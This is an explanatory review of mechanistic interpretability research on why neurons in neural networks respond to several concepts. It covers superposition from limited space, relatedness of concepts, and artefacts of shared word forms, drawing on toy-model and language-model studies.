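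The same total overlap can do different amounts of harm. Four directions in a plane have a minimum total overlap of 4, whether they form two perpendicular opposite pairs or are spaced 45 degrees apart. In the opposite pairs, every nonzero overlap is negative, so ReLU removes its effect when only one feature is active. The 45-degree arrangement has some positive overlaps, which produce weak readings of features that are not present.

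Linear decoders recover features poorly when they overlap this much. If the five features of the pentagon are uncorrelated and have equal variance, reading them by dot product gives a total squared error of 7.5 times that variance, while guessing each feature's average gives only 5 times. The best linear decoder, which may read features along different directions from those the layer uses to store them, reduces the error to 3 times the variance.

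The width a layer needs therefore depends on the decoder as well as the number of features. Shi and colleagues report that if at most *k* features are active at once, a single linear decoder needs a width that grows almost as fast as $k^2$. A decoder that searches for the smallest set of features consistent with the activations can work with a width that grows in proportion to *k*, if the feature directions are suitable. In both cases the total number of features matters much less, because the required width grows only with its logarithm.

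### Whether training finds these arrangements

The calculations show what a layer could do. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues tested in 2022 whether training leads to the same arrangements. They trained small networks to squeeze *d* artificial feature values into *m* numbers and rebuild them:

$$\hat f = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b),$$

where the columns of *W* are the feature directions and *b* is a constant for each feature. A negative constant removes small false readings. Each feature was zero with a chosen probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The researchers also gave each feature an importance, which multiplied its squared error during training.

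With five features of different importance and two dimensions, the result depended on how rare the features were:

| How often each feature was zero | What the network stored |
|---|---|
| Never | The two most important features, in perpendicular directions |
| 80% of the time | The four most important features, in two opposite pairs |
| 90% of the time | All five features, in a pentagon |

Networks without the final ReLU stored only as many features as they had dimensions, no matter how rare the features were.

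Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension to map the effect of importance. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, and the frequency of both features from 100% to 1%. The second feature was either dropped, shared the dimension with the first, or took it over. The changes between these outcomes were sharp. When they calculated the boundaries, they compared only three possible arrangements. Tom McGrath later calculated the exact loss for a version without the constant *b* and found another outcome, in which two frequent and important features point in the same direction even though they are unrelated, so the decoder can't distinguish them.

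A feature's share of the layer can also be a fraction of a dimension,

$$C_i = \frac{|w_i|^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2},$$

which is 1 for a feature with a direction of its own, 1/2 for one in an opposite pair, 2/3 in the triangle and 2/5 in the pentagon. The shares can't add up to more than *m*. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at a few such fractions. They thought this geometry might be partly a quirk of their toy model.

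*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) examines how the training objective rewards sharing and gives an exact condition for sharing in one simplified model. The condition uses kurtosis, $E[f^4]/E[f^2]^2$, which is high when most of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. If kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution, features of intermediate importance each get a fraction of a dimension, while below 3 every feature gets a whole dimension or none. If a feature is 1 or −1 with equal probability, *p* in total, and otherwise zero, its kurtosis is 1/*p*, so it can share only if it is nonzero in less than a third of inputs.

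### From shared dimensions to shared neurons

One could rotate the stored values in these networks without changing the output, so the results so far don't concern neurons in the usual sense. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the middle layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. Neurons tended to represent one feature each when features were common, but represented several when features were rare. At intermediate frequencies, the same layer contained both kinds of neurons. The researchers trained 1,000 networks for each setting and showed the one with the lowest loss, so these results describe the best solutions more than the typical ones. The added ReLU also didn't help with the task, and the trained networks bypassed it where possible.

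In a second task, the network had to compute the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons. An exact solution needs two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features exactly. When features were rare enough, the trained networks handled more than 20 by sharing neurons. Many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for a few others.

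The strongest activations of such a neuron nearly always come from its main feature, while weak activations may come from any of its other features. The scene classifier showed the same pattern, since raising the activation threshold removed most false alarms. But the match is only suggestive, because a neuron that responds strongly to crosswalks and weakly to anything that looks like one would also behave this way. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear which of their findings would carry over to real networks.

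Later work examines how overlap affects a network's weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard the resulting interference as a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, rather than why it gave one particular answer.

### When overlap helps

In the networks described so far, features were mostly independent, and overlap was a drawback of storing more of them. Prieto and colleagues studied features that tend to occur together. They took the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia text, leaving out words such as "the", and recorded which of them appeared in each passage. They then trained networks to compress and rebuild these lists.

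"December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passages, and their directions overlapped in the networks. The presence of "December" therefore raised the reading for "Christmas", and the higher reading was usually correct. The months formed a circle, and words for seasons and holidays lay near the months they occur with.

Lack of space encouraged this arrangement. The words formed clear clusters by meaning with 200 dimensions and weaker ones with 800, but the clusters returned at 800 when the researchers added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Storing *d* features separately requires a total squared weight of about *d*, while placing them in the *m* directions in which the data vary most requires only *m*, so the penalty favours overlap even when there is more space.

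These results support the space-saving explanation but change what it predicts. When a network is short of space, the meaning of features should have little effect on which ones share a neuron if the features are independent, but if they are correlated, related features may overlap because that makes compression more accurate.

### Sharing without a shortage of space

Neurons can also be shared when there is plenty of room, as in the rotated layer with beds and lamps. Computation can have the same effect as rotation. One way to multiply *x* by *y* is to calculate

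$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4},$$

and a neuron that helps to approximate the first square will respond to both *x* and *y*, even if the layer has hundreds of idle neurons.

Chance is another cause. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, studied networks with at least as many neurons as features and found that some neurons still became polysemantic. They call this incidental polysemanticity. In their toy model it arises as follows:

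1. Training starts from random weights, so each feature happens to have a larger weight on one neuron than on the others.
2. Training strengthens large weights faster than small ones, while a penalty on activations shrinks all of them by the same amount. The small weights die out and each feature ends up on a single neuron.
3. Two features sometimes start with their largest weights on the same neuron. If the weights have the same sign, the features interfere and one of them gets pushed off.
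4. If the weights have opposite signs, ReLU separates the features, as in $h = f_1 - f_2$. Nothing in training then drives them apart, and the neuron keeps both.

With *n* features and *m* neurons, there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features. Each pair has a 1/*m* chance of starting on the same neuron and a one-half chance of having opposite signs, so about $n^2/4m$ pairs should end up sharing a neuron. For 256 features, that is about 64 pairs in a layer of 256 neurons and 4 pairs in a layer of 4,096. The networks that Lecomte and colleagues trained came close to these numbers.

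Their training inputs contained only one feature at a time, so chance sharing may be less durable than it appears in their results. If both features of a pair sometimes appeared together, they would cancel, which would create pressure during training to separate them. In one experiment by Prieto and colleagues, 12 correlated features did appear together, and the overlap disappeared once the network had 12 dimensions. But that network also had no penalty on activations, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

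Features that share a neuron by chance can meet both parts of the definition of superposition, because their directions overlap and a ReLU decoder recovers them. Showing that two features are in superposition therefore would not prove that the network lacked space. Proving that would require showing that a decoder can recover more features than the layer has neurons.

### The evidence from trained networks

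Nobody has a complete list of the features in a trained network, so the evidence there is indirect. In a 2025 study described by Shi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues predicted that the loss of a model with heavy superposition would fall in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the model's width, because the average squared overlap between randomly placed directions is 1/*m*. In published language models, the loss fell in proportion to 1/*m*<sup>0.91 ± 0.04</sup>, close to the prediction. But Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and looked for overlap only in the part of the model that scores the next token, so their result doesn't show why neurons in the middle of a model respond to several concepts.

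In 2026, Kong and colleagues increased the number of neurons by splitting them into neurons with fewer connections each, keeping the total number of connections the same. On logical tasks, this made neurons less polysemantic and improved accuracy, most of all where neurons had been carrying the most features. This is consistent with neurons being shared for lack of space. However, wider layers also have fewer chance collisions, so less sharing after the split doesn't by itself rule out chance. The gain in accuracy is better evidence for a shortage, because removing harmless collisions should not improve accuracy.

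Shi and colleagues conclude that toy models establish the trade-off between space and interference, but that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemantic neurons in a trained model. Some apparent sharing may have none of these causes. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that a neuron can seem to respond to several concepts when the inputs merely contain the same word. Lecomte and colleagues call for measuring how much performance a network loses as its neurons become less polysemantic. A large loss would suggest that the network needed the space, while a small one would mean that much of the sharing was avoidable.

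## The explanation that neurons are shared because concepts are related

Concepts may also share neurons because they are related. A neuron that helps a network recognize fur should respond to both cats and dogs, and a separate fur neuron for each animal would be redundant even if the layer had spare neurons. The concepts could share a property such as fur, a role (two words that both start a loop in a program), or just the contexts they appear in, as cats and dogs both appear in text about pets.

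If this explanation is right, more closely related concepts should share more neurons. If neurons are instead shared through compression that relies on ReLU to remove interference, concepts that tend to occur together should share fewer. When a neuron stores two concepts in opposite directions, errors occur only if both are present. If both are present in a fraction *q* of inputs, the average squared error is 2*q*. Reserving the neuron for one concept gives an error of *p*, the fraction of inputs in which each concept occurs. Sharing therefore reduces the error only if *q* is less than half of *p*. Rare, unrelated concepts almost never occur together, but if half of the texts about dogs also mention cats, sharing has no benefit.

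### Overlap, chance and the ceiling

Studies report overlap in two ways. If two concepts have sets *A* and *B* of *k* neurons each, one can divide the number of neurons in both sets by *k*, or by the number in either set, which gives the Jaccard index:

$$s = \frac{|A \cap B|}{k}, \qquad J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{s}{2 - s}.$$

The two numbers can look very different. When sets share a quarter of their neurons, *s* is 0.25 but *J* is only 0.14.

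Both *s* and *J* are hard to interpret without the value expected by chance, which depends on the size of the sets. Two random sets that each contain 5% of a network's neurons share 0.25% of the neurons and together cover 9.75%, so *s* is 0.05 and *J* is about 0.026. Haider and colleagues found a 60% overlap in GPT-2 between sets that each contained 30% of the neurons, which is only twice the chance level. The same overlap between sets of 5% would be twelve times the chance level.

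This calculation treats all neurons as equally likely to belong to a set, but some neurons respond to nearly everything. If each concept's 5% came at random from the same fifth of the network, two unrelated concepts would share 25% of their neurons on average. A safer baseline is the overlap between clearly unrelated concepts, measured in the same way.

Measurement noise also keeps the maximum overlap below 1. If a researcher measures one concept twice with different inputs, the two sets of neurons will not match exactly, and two different concepts are unlikely to match better than that.

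### Python constructs in a code model

The most careful measurement of this kind is a single-author preprint about one model. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) examined OpenCoder-1.5B, a small language model for writing code. The concepts are "constructs" of the programming language Python, such as the `for` loop or the built-in function `len`. The neurons are the 147,456 units inside the model's 24 MLP layers, where a nonlinear function applies to each unit separately. For each construct, the procedure is:

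1. Generate 720 short programs that contain the construct. Names, nesting and nearby code vary at the rates found in a collection of 253,398 Python files.
2. Generate 720 more in which the same token appears outside that role, for example the word "for" in a comment.
3. Express each neuron's activation at that token in standard deviations from its mean on ordinary code at similar positions.
4. Subtract the neuron's average over the second set from its average over the first. A neuron that averages 2.5 on loops and 0.5 on the other uses of "for" scores 2.
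5. Keep the 5% of neurons with the highest scores. Wilam calls these 7,373 neurons the construct's carriers.

Wilam drew every set of programs twice, so the agreement between the two draws gives the ceiling. Of 188 constructs, 169 passed a check that the model reads the same token in both sets. These are some of the overlaps (*s*) at the end of training:

| Carrier sets compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
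| Two random sets | 0.050 |
| The `global` statement and the function `globals` | 0.094 |
| The `del` statement and the function `delattr` | 0.200 |
| `for` in a loop and `for` in a comprehension | 0.250–0.266 |
| `if` as a statement and `if` inside an expression | 0.266 |
| `for` loop, indented and not indented | 0.494 |
| `for` loop, two draws of programs | 0.872 |

A comprehension is a one-line expression that builds a list or similar collection, as in `[x + 1 for x in numbers]`. Like a `for` loop, it uses the word `for` and steps through a series of items, but it has a different place in the grammar.

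The chance level of 0.05 is somewhat too low, because carriers are concentrated among neurons that belong to many constructs' sets, but it can't be far too low. The pairs with `globals` and `delattr` have the highest overlap that Wilam names among constructs from different categories, so nearly all other such pairs must share less than a tenth of their carriers. The two uses of `for` share well over a tenth.

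The figure may understate how alike they are. For constructs that share a token, an average of about a fifth of the comparison programs use the token in the other construct's role, so a neuron that responds equally to loops and comprehensions scores lower for both.

The indented and unindented loops are the best evidence that carriers follow a role. OpenCoder's vocabulary has separate tokens for the two, and their starting vectors are as unrelated as those of a random pair of tokens. Yet the two loops share about half of their carriers, or 59% of what the ceiling allows. Across twelve keywords with this property, that percentage ranges from 44% for `match` to 71% for `try`. However, both versions of a loop come from the same eight program templates, while loops and comprehensions have separate ones, so some of the higher overlap may come from similar surrounding code.

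### Which kinds of relatedness count

Wilam grouped the 169 constructs by how much their carriers overlapped, using all 14,196 pairs, to find out what constructs with many shared carriers have in common. The groups matched kinds of built-in names well. Exceptions (names for errors, such as `KeyboardInterrupt`) and warnings each formed groups that contained nothing else. Built-in functions and types formed groups that were 86% and 73% pure, respectively. But the only family from the grammar that formed a group was the four kinds of comprehension. Statements were not grouped separately from expressions, nor were statements that contain other statements grouped together.

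Wilam concludes that sharing follows the inventory of names and not the grammar. The link to names is well supported. The claim that sharing doesn't follow the grammar is weaker, because only 26 of the 169 constructs are elements of the grammar and the other 143 are built-in names. The token check had removed function and class definitions, assignments and most operators, so many grammatical categories had few members left.

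The result also doesn't show which kind of relatedness leads concepts to share neurons. Exceptions have a common purpose, but they also appear in the same places in programs, after `raise` or `except`. The pairs `del` and `delattr`, and `global` and `globals`, do similar jobs but are also spelled similarly, so some of their overlap may come from spelling.

### Whether the carriers matter to the model

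Wilam tested the carriers by ablation in 16 constructs where Python's grammar fixes a later token, such as the colon after `for x in y`. At the end of training, setting a construct's carriers to zero raised the model's loss on these tokens by a median of 0.40 nats more than zeroing a random set of the same size, equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct token by a third. Zeroing the carriers raised the loss more than the random average for 14 of the 16 constructs, and more than any of the 320 random sets for 8 of them. The effect varied widely across constructs and was 5.95 nats for `try`.

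This is good evidence that the carriers do something, but it does little to explain why constructs share them. Wilam removed whole sets and measured the loss only for the construct they belonged to. If the neurons common to loops and comprehensions carry knowledge about both, removing just those neurons should harm both and leave unrelated constructs intact. The random sets are also a weak baseline, because carriers tend to serve many constructs. Removing them might do more general damage than removing typical neurons, even if they have no specific role in `for`.

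Constructs that shared carriers were still easy to tell apart. Linear probes separated a construct from other uses of its token with a median accuracy of 99.8% or more at every trained checkpoint tested, and they separated loops from comprehensions just as well. In an untrained copy of the model, they reached 65% on the residual stream and 80% on the neurons inside the layers. Because the trained scores are so close to 100%, probe accuracy can't be used to rank pairs of constructs by how related they are, but overlap can.

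The amount that two constructs share can increase during training while the particular neurons they share keep changing. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed the same constructs through two trillion tokens of training. Only 14% of the carriers found at 84 billion tokens were still carriers at the end, and zeroing the old set at that point did no clear harm beyond that of zeroing random sets. Over the same training, the similarity between indented and unindented loops rose from 44% of the ceiling at the first checkpoint to 59% at the last. Relatedness might explain how much two constructs share, but something else would have to explain which neurons they share.

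These results come from one model and one programming language, and Wilam lists testing a second model as work still to be done. The readings come from one position in short programs, with a median length of 55 tokens. Coarser definitions of ordinary activation change the set of carriers, though a median of 73% to 87% of the set stays the same. The programs with and without a construct were supposed to contain other constructs at similar rates, but for eight statements, including `for`, `if` and `try`, they did not. The data allowed a correction for only two statements, `with` and `for`. The correction changed which neurons Wilam's method picked out for `with` but left the `for` neurons unchanged.

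### Comparing overlap with human judgements

Wilam's categories come from a programming manual, so they show only whether two constructs are of the same kind. In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) used a graded measure instead. They compared human ratings of how similar two words are with neuron overlap in Pythia language models with 70 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters.

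For each word, they had another language model write sentences containing it. They then tested how well every neuron detected the word, using 400 of those sentences and 1,000 sentences about other words. A neuron's score was its average precision, which is 1 if every sentence with the word activates it more strongly than every sentence without. A neuron unrelated to the word would score about 0.29, since 400 of the 1,400 sentences contain the word. Neurons that scored above 0.5 counted as the word's "experts". When the researchers repeated this with different sentences in a pilot study on GPT-2, the expert sets had a Jaccard index of about 0.8, which is a rough ceiling for overlap.

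Across 1,000 pairs of words, the Jaccard index of the expert sets correlated strongly with human ratings. The rank correlation was 0.70 in the smallest model, 0.77 in the middle one and 0.79 in the largest, compared with 0.84 for agreement between people. The expert sets differ in size, and larger sets overlap more by chance. Two sets that each contain 5% of the neurons have a chance Jaccard index of 0.026, while two sets of 20% have one of 0.11. However, these differences in size would mostly weaken the correlation with human ratings and could hardly produce one this strong.

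Fedzechkina and colleagues also looked for hierarchies. They chose ten categories with four members each, such as "animal" with "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah". They took the neurons that were experts for all four members and asked how many were also experts for the category's name. In the largest model, the results were:

| Category | Real members | Random mix of members | Members of a random category |
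|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 32% | 3% | 6% |
| Animal | 42% | 1% | 8% |
| Colour | 54% | 5% | 3% |
| Vegetable | 69% | 6% | 11% |
| Sport | 76% | 9% | 13% |
| Average of all ten | 58% | 6% | 8% |

The last column is the stricter baseline because its members are related to each other but usually not to the category's name. It rules out the possibility that neurons shared by any four related words also respond to any category name.

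Two members of a category often shared more experts with each other than with the category itself. "Motorcycle" and "bicycle", for example, overlapped more than either did with "vehicle". One might expect the most overlap with the category if concepts shared experts only because members have the category's properties. Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest that members may overlap more because they appear in more similar contexts. The sentences they used could also contribute, since, as they point out, a sentence about cats may mention dogs. A neuron that detects dogs would then also do fairly well at detecting sentences about cats.

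They conclude that expert neurons match human judgements better than embeddings, the vectors that a model produces for single words, whose correlation with those judgements was only 0.25. But an expert set draws on 400 sentences about a word, while the embedding came from the word alone. Averaging all the activations over the same sentences and comparing the resulting vectors would be a fairer test of neurons against directions. The high correlation is strong evidence that related words have similar patterns of activation, but weaker evidence that single neurons are the right place to look for those patterns. The researchers also did not ablate or activate the shared experts to see what they do.

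### Neurons shared between programming languages

Whole programming languages can serve as concepts too. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, studied 11 of them, along with English, in CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how often each neuron's activation exceeded zero on text in each language, then rescaled these rates so that they added up to 1. For a neuron with rescaled rate $p_z$ for language *z*, the score is the entropy,

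$$-\sum_z p_z \log p_z.$$

A neuron that is active for only one language scores 0. One that is equally active for Java and C# only scores 0.69, and one that is equally active for all 12 languages scores 2.48. The researchers selected neurons with low scores and high activity in a given language, turned them off, and measured how much worse the model predicted text in every language.

In Llama 3.1, turning off a language's neurons usually harmed that language most, and the difference widened as the researchers turned off more of them. It widened less for C#, Java, C++ and HTML. A separate test gives a reason for the C# and Java results. Kargaran and colleagues took 581 pieces of code, each written in the same seven languages, and counted how often a piece's activations were closer to those of its translation than to those of any other piece. C# was the best aligned with the other languages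 overall, followed closely by Java and the other relatives of C.

In CodeLlama, turning off neurons had little effect, and turning off more than 12,500 sometimes harmed performance in the other languages more than in the target language. Only English had neurons that clearly mattered more to it than to the others. Kargaran and colleagues suspect that CodeLlama's long training on code made its neurons more shared, but they did not test this.

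The pattern fits the relatedness explanation but is weak evidence for it. C# and Java are only two cases, and HTML behaved similarly despite having little in common with them. The alignment score also comes from the model's own activations, so unlike human ratings, it isn't an independent measure of relatedness. Two languages that produce similar activations will probably share neurons, whatever the reason for the similarity. The researchers also selected neurons that were active in few languages, which excluded the most widely shared neurons from the comparison.

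In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) selected neurons using both their activation and the effect of that activation on the model's loss. They report finding neurons specialised for one programming language, others important for all of them, and a pattern that reflects the family relations between languages.

### Concept cells in the human brain

Neuroscientists have made a similar comparison in people. The medial temporal lobe, a part of the brain involved in memory, contains "concept cells" that respond to a particular person or place in many different pictures. De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, recorded such neurons in patients undergoing neurosurgery. When a neuron responded to more than one concept, the concepts were typically related, according to the patients'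 ratings and a measure based on the web.

*When shared concept cells support associations* (Gastaldi, Schwalger and colleagues, 2021) estimates that each concept involves 0.23% of the neurons in the region, so two concepts would share 0.23% of their cells by chance. Estimates from recordings put the shared fraction at less than 1% for two arbitrary concepts and about 4% to 5% for associated ones, roughly 20 times chance.

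That is a higher multiple of chance than the two uses of `for` reach (five), but small sets allow much higher multiples. Two sets that each contain 5% of the neurons overlap at most 20 times as much as chance, when they are identical. Overlaps between sets of different sizes can be compared by how far each is from chance towards a complete match, $(s - c)/(1 - c)$, where *s* is the overlap and *c* is the chance level. By this measure, associated concept cells are about 4% to 5% of the way to a complete match, and the two uses of `for` are about 21% of the way.

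Gastaldi and colleagues also calculated how many neurons two concepts can share and still be recalled separately. In their model, the neurons for a concept excite one another, so activating some of them activates the rest. With the parameters they chose, two concepts that share more than 22% of their neurons merge, and recalling one always recalls the other. Concepts that share too few neurons can't be reliably associated.

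The upper limit on sharing doesn't apply to OpenCoder, where loops and comprehensions share more than 22% of their carriers and a probe still tells them apart almost perfectly. Merging requires neurons to keep exciting one another until both sets are active, but a language model passes activations through its layers only once for each token. A linear probe needs only some difference between the two patterns to tell them apart.

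Concepts can be related because they share properties or because they have occurred together. In the brain data, having occurred together can be enough for two concepts to share a concept cell. A friend and the town where you met have no property in common, but learning to associate a person with a place can make a neuron that responded to one of them respond to the other.

### When both explanations hold

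Occurring together is what made the simple compression model predict less sharing, so it may seem that the two explanations conflict. They do so only if the concepts have to point in opposite directions. The neuron could instead store them in the same direction, $h = f_1 + f_2$, and read each one as *h*/2. This is exactly right when both concepts are present or both are absent. When only one is present, it reads 0.5 for each, for a total squared error of 0.5. The average errors, as multiples of how often each concept occurs, are:

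| How often the second concept is present when the first is | Opposite directions | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 1.60 | 0.20 |

Reserving the neuron for one concept gives an error of 1. So the best way to save space is to put concepts that rarely occur together in opposite directions and those that often do in the same direction. A correlation between overlap and relatedness therefore doesn't rule out compression as the reason neurons are shared.

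Overlap measures may also miss some shared neurons. Wilam counts neurons that a concept activates strongly, as do Fedzechkina and colleagues. If one concept raises a neuron's activation and another lowers it, the neuron does not count as shared, even though it carries information about both. Sharing will then appear to depend more on relatedness than it does.

Prieto and colleagues, whose networks compress lists of the words in a passage, found both mechanisms affecting the word "Beatles". Their network could hardly recover the word when it was alone in the list. In real passages, where the band members' surnames often appear too, the network recovered it better than it did the word alone in 81% of cases. The surnames raised the reading for "Beatles", as "December" did for "Christmas". In passages that contained similar words but not "Beatles", ReLU removed the weaker false readings. In a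 network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words well enough to pass the researchers' test, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder.

Another of their experiments comes closer to showing sharing based purely on a common property. They trained a small network to predict the direction from one American city to another, using the 1,000 largest cities. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities occurred together more often than others. The network learned directions in activation space for a city's two coordinates, and a probe could use them to locate cities it had not seen ($R^2$ = 0.98). Keeping only these directions left the network 93% accurate, down from 98%, while removing them cut accuracy to 22%. Nearby cities have similar values along these directions because the task depends on location. A shortage of space or co-occurrence isn't needed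 to explain this similarity, although the result concerns directions and not single neurons.

Changing a network's width could help distinguish these causes. Extra neurons should reduce sharing that comes from a lack of space, but a property useful for several concepts should remain useful in a wider network. The Pythia results give some support to shared useful properties as the cause, since overlap tracked human ratings as well with 12 billion parameters as with 1 billion. But the correlation shows only which pairs overlap more than others, not how much they overlap, and a larger model may also learn more concepts to fill the space. A clearer test would be to train networks of different widths on the same data and measure the overlap of related and unrelated pairs separately.

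## The objection that measured sharing is partly an artefact

Some of the neuron sharing that researchers measure may come from the inputs they compare, rather than from the network saving space or the concepts being related. For example, a neuron that responds to sentences about lenders and sentences about riversides may look polysemantic when it only detects the word "bank", if all those sentences contain it.

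### The word or its meaning

Ait Hou and Hwa, in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much overlap in language models comes from shared words. They compared pairs of sentences in four conditions:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" as lender in both | "bank" as lender, "bank" as riverside |
| **Different word** | a word and its synonym | two unrelated words |

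If overlap came mainly from meaning, synonyms should overlap more than two senses of "bank". The researchers tested 407 nouns and verbs, each with two clearly different senses, in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They took sentences from SemCor, a collection in which people have marked the sense of each word, and recorded neuron activations inside the MLP layers at the tested word. In all nine models, two senses of one word overlapped more than two synonyms did. The result also held for Wikipedia sentences in the three models they retested.

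The largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, had an average overlap of 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. These are cosine similarities between whole patterns of activation, averaged over layers, so they do not mean that 11.7% of neurons are shared. To compare models, Ait Hou and Hwa divide the difference by the full range of overlap. With *M* for the mean overlap in a condition, the lexical contribution ratio is

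$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{same word, different meaning}} - M_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{M_{\text{both same}} - M_{\text{both different}}}.$$

For LLaMA-2-70B, $R_{\text{lex}}$ is 0.45, which means that the shared word contributes about 73% of the overlap, not 45%, if the effects of word and meaning add. If a shared word adds *w* to the overlap, a shared meaning adds *m*, and sharing both adds *w* + *m*, then $R_{\text{lex}}$ is (*w* − *m*)/(*w* + *m*) and the word's part of the total is $(1 + R_{\text{lex}})/2$. A ratio of zero means that word and meaning contribute equally.

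This calculation fails if the two effects interact. Ait Hou and Hwa report an interaction below 0.04 in every model and call it small. But LLaMA-2-70B's full range is only about 0.09 (0.041 divided by 0.45), so an interaction near 0.04 would matter a great deal for that model.

In GPT-2, the ratio falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, which lowers the word's part from about 87% to 65%. GPT-2's word vectors already have a ratio of 0.71 before any layer processes them. Every layer after the first has a lower ratio than that, so the simplest reading is that the model starts with the word and gradually adds the meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the layers do more than pass on the initial ratio, because the first layer's ratio is slightly higher. In ELECTRA, the ratio instead drops to 0.25 halfway through and climbs back to 0.54 by the end.

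Two features of the test's design favour word form over meaning. First, GPT-2 and LLaMA process text from left to right, so their activations for "bank" in "the bank of the river" can't reflect "river", the word that shows which sense applies. BERT processes the whole sentence at once, and its ratio in the last layer is lower, at 0.21. Second, the test compares an exact match in form with an approximate match in meaning, because synonyms seldom mean exactly the same thing.

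### Neurons that ignore the sense

To find out what individual neurons respond to, Ait Hou and Hwa gave each neuron a sense selectivity index for each word. If the neuron's mean activations for the two senses are $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, and $\sigma$ is the pooled standard deviation within the senses, the index is

$$\text{SSI} = \frac{|\mu_A - \mu_B|}{\sigma}.$$

For example, a neuron that averages 3.0 for lenders and 2.8 for riversides, with a standard deviation of 0.5, has an index of 0.4. If it averaged 1.5 for riversides, the index would be 3. A neuron counts as sense-selective if its index is above 2, and as sense-blind if its index is below 0.5 and it is more active than the median.

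Fewer than 1% of GPT-2's neurons were sense-selective in any layer, and some of those may have qualified by chance because each sense has only 5 to 15 sentences. Assuming normally distributed activations, about 1.3% of neurons with no real preference would score above 2 by chance with five sentences per sense, and about 0.03% would with ten.

A sense-blind neuron isn't necessarily a word detector, since a neuron that responds to all nouns also responds alike to both senses of "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa therefore looked for "form detectors", neurons that respond consistently to every sentence with a certain word and differently to other words. Of these, 67.3% were sense-blind and 0.1% were sense-selective. They present this as an independent check because it uses no sense labels, but their selection already favours sense-blind neurons, since a neuron that responds differently to the two senses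 can't respond consistently to all of a word's sentences.

The researchers also trained probes to identify a word's sense from different groups of neurons. Sense-selective neurons gave 91.1% accuracy, which is unsurprising because the researchers chose them for separating the senses. Random neurons gave 68.9% and sense-blind neurons 41.9%. Probes on every group identified the word itself about 85% of the time. In a second test, on 20 ambiguous nouns, sense-blind neurons gave 83.6% accuracy, compared with 88.3% for all neurons together. Some of that accuracy may come from one sense being much more common than the other, but neurons that barely distinguish two senses individually can also distinguish them as a group.

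For the ablation test, they replaced the activations of 142 neurons with their averages and measured the change in GPT-2's perplexity over 53 words:

| Neurons replaced | Sentences with sense A | Sentences with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The effect on sense B is large and specific. The effect on sense A could be noise, since it is smaller than the change from removing random neurons, which went in the other direction. Removing sense-blind neurons did almost nothing, which supports the claim that they don't carry the sense but gives no evidence that the model uses them to recognise words. If the model did use them, and no other neurons could replace them, removing them should have harmed both senses.

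### Latents that blend senses

In sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate what neurons mix, 18% to 36% of the latents active on an ambiguous word still responded about equally to both senses, depending on the layer and the model. In GPT-2's first layer, an ambiguous word activated an average of 33.6 of about 32,000 latents, and 10.4 of those responded about equally to both senses. An autoencoder four times as large gave nearly the same percentages, so a shortage of latents is probably not the cause.

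One latent responded about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes word form, but a latent that responds to 232 words can't be identifying any one of them. It is better described as a unit that responds to a wide range of inputs, which the index can't distinguish from a word detector.

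Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, reached a more favourable result. They used 1,112 pairs of contexts containing the same word, with different meanings in half of the pairs, and checked whether the same latent was the most active in both contexts. From about the sixth layer of GPT-2, different meanings more often had different top latents. This is compatible with the blending, because the strongest latent can depend on the meaning while weaker ones depend on the word. They also acknowledge a weakness in the measure, which gives the highest possible score to an autoencoder that activates at random. Their autoencoders reproduced deeper layers less accurately, so some of the improvement with depth could be noise.

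### What the correction removes

Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that "a substantial portion" of measured polysemanticity is really word identity, but their own correction changes much less than this suggests. It lowers each form detector's polysemanticity score by the layer's average score multiplied by $R_{\text{lex}}$. In GPT-2, this removed the polysemantic label from 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one middle layer and 10.4% on average across layers.

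The researchers describe this as a conservative lower bound because they corrected only the 50 strongest form detectors for each word, about 1.6% of a layer's neurons. They report that about 57% of the input pairs that activate flagged neurons share a word. But they built the collection around ambiguous words, which makes such pairs far more common than in ordinary text. A neuron can also remain polysemantic without those pairs if some of the remaining pairs show unrelated concepts.

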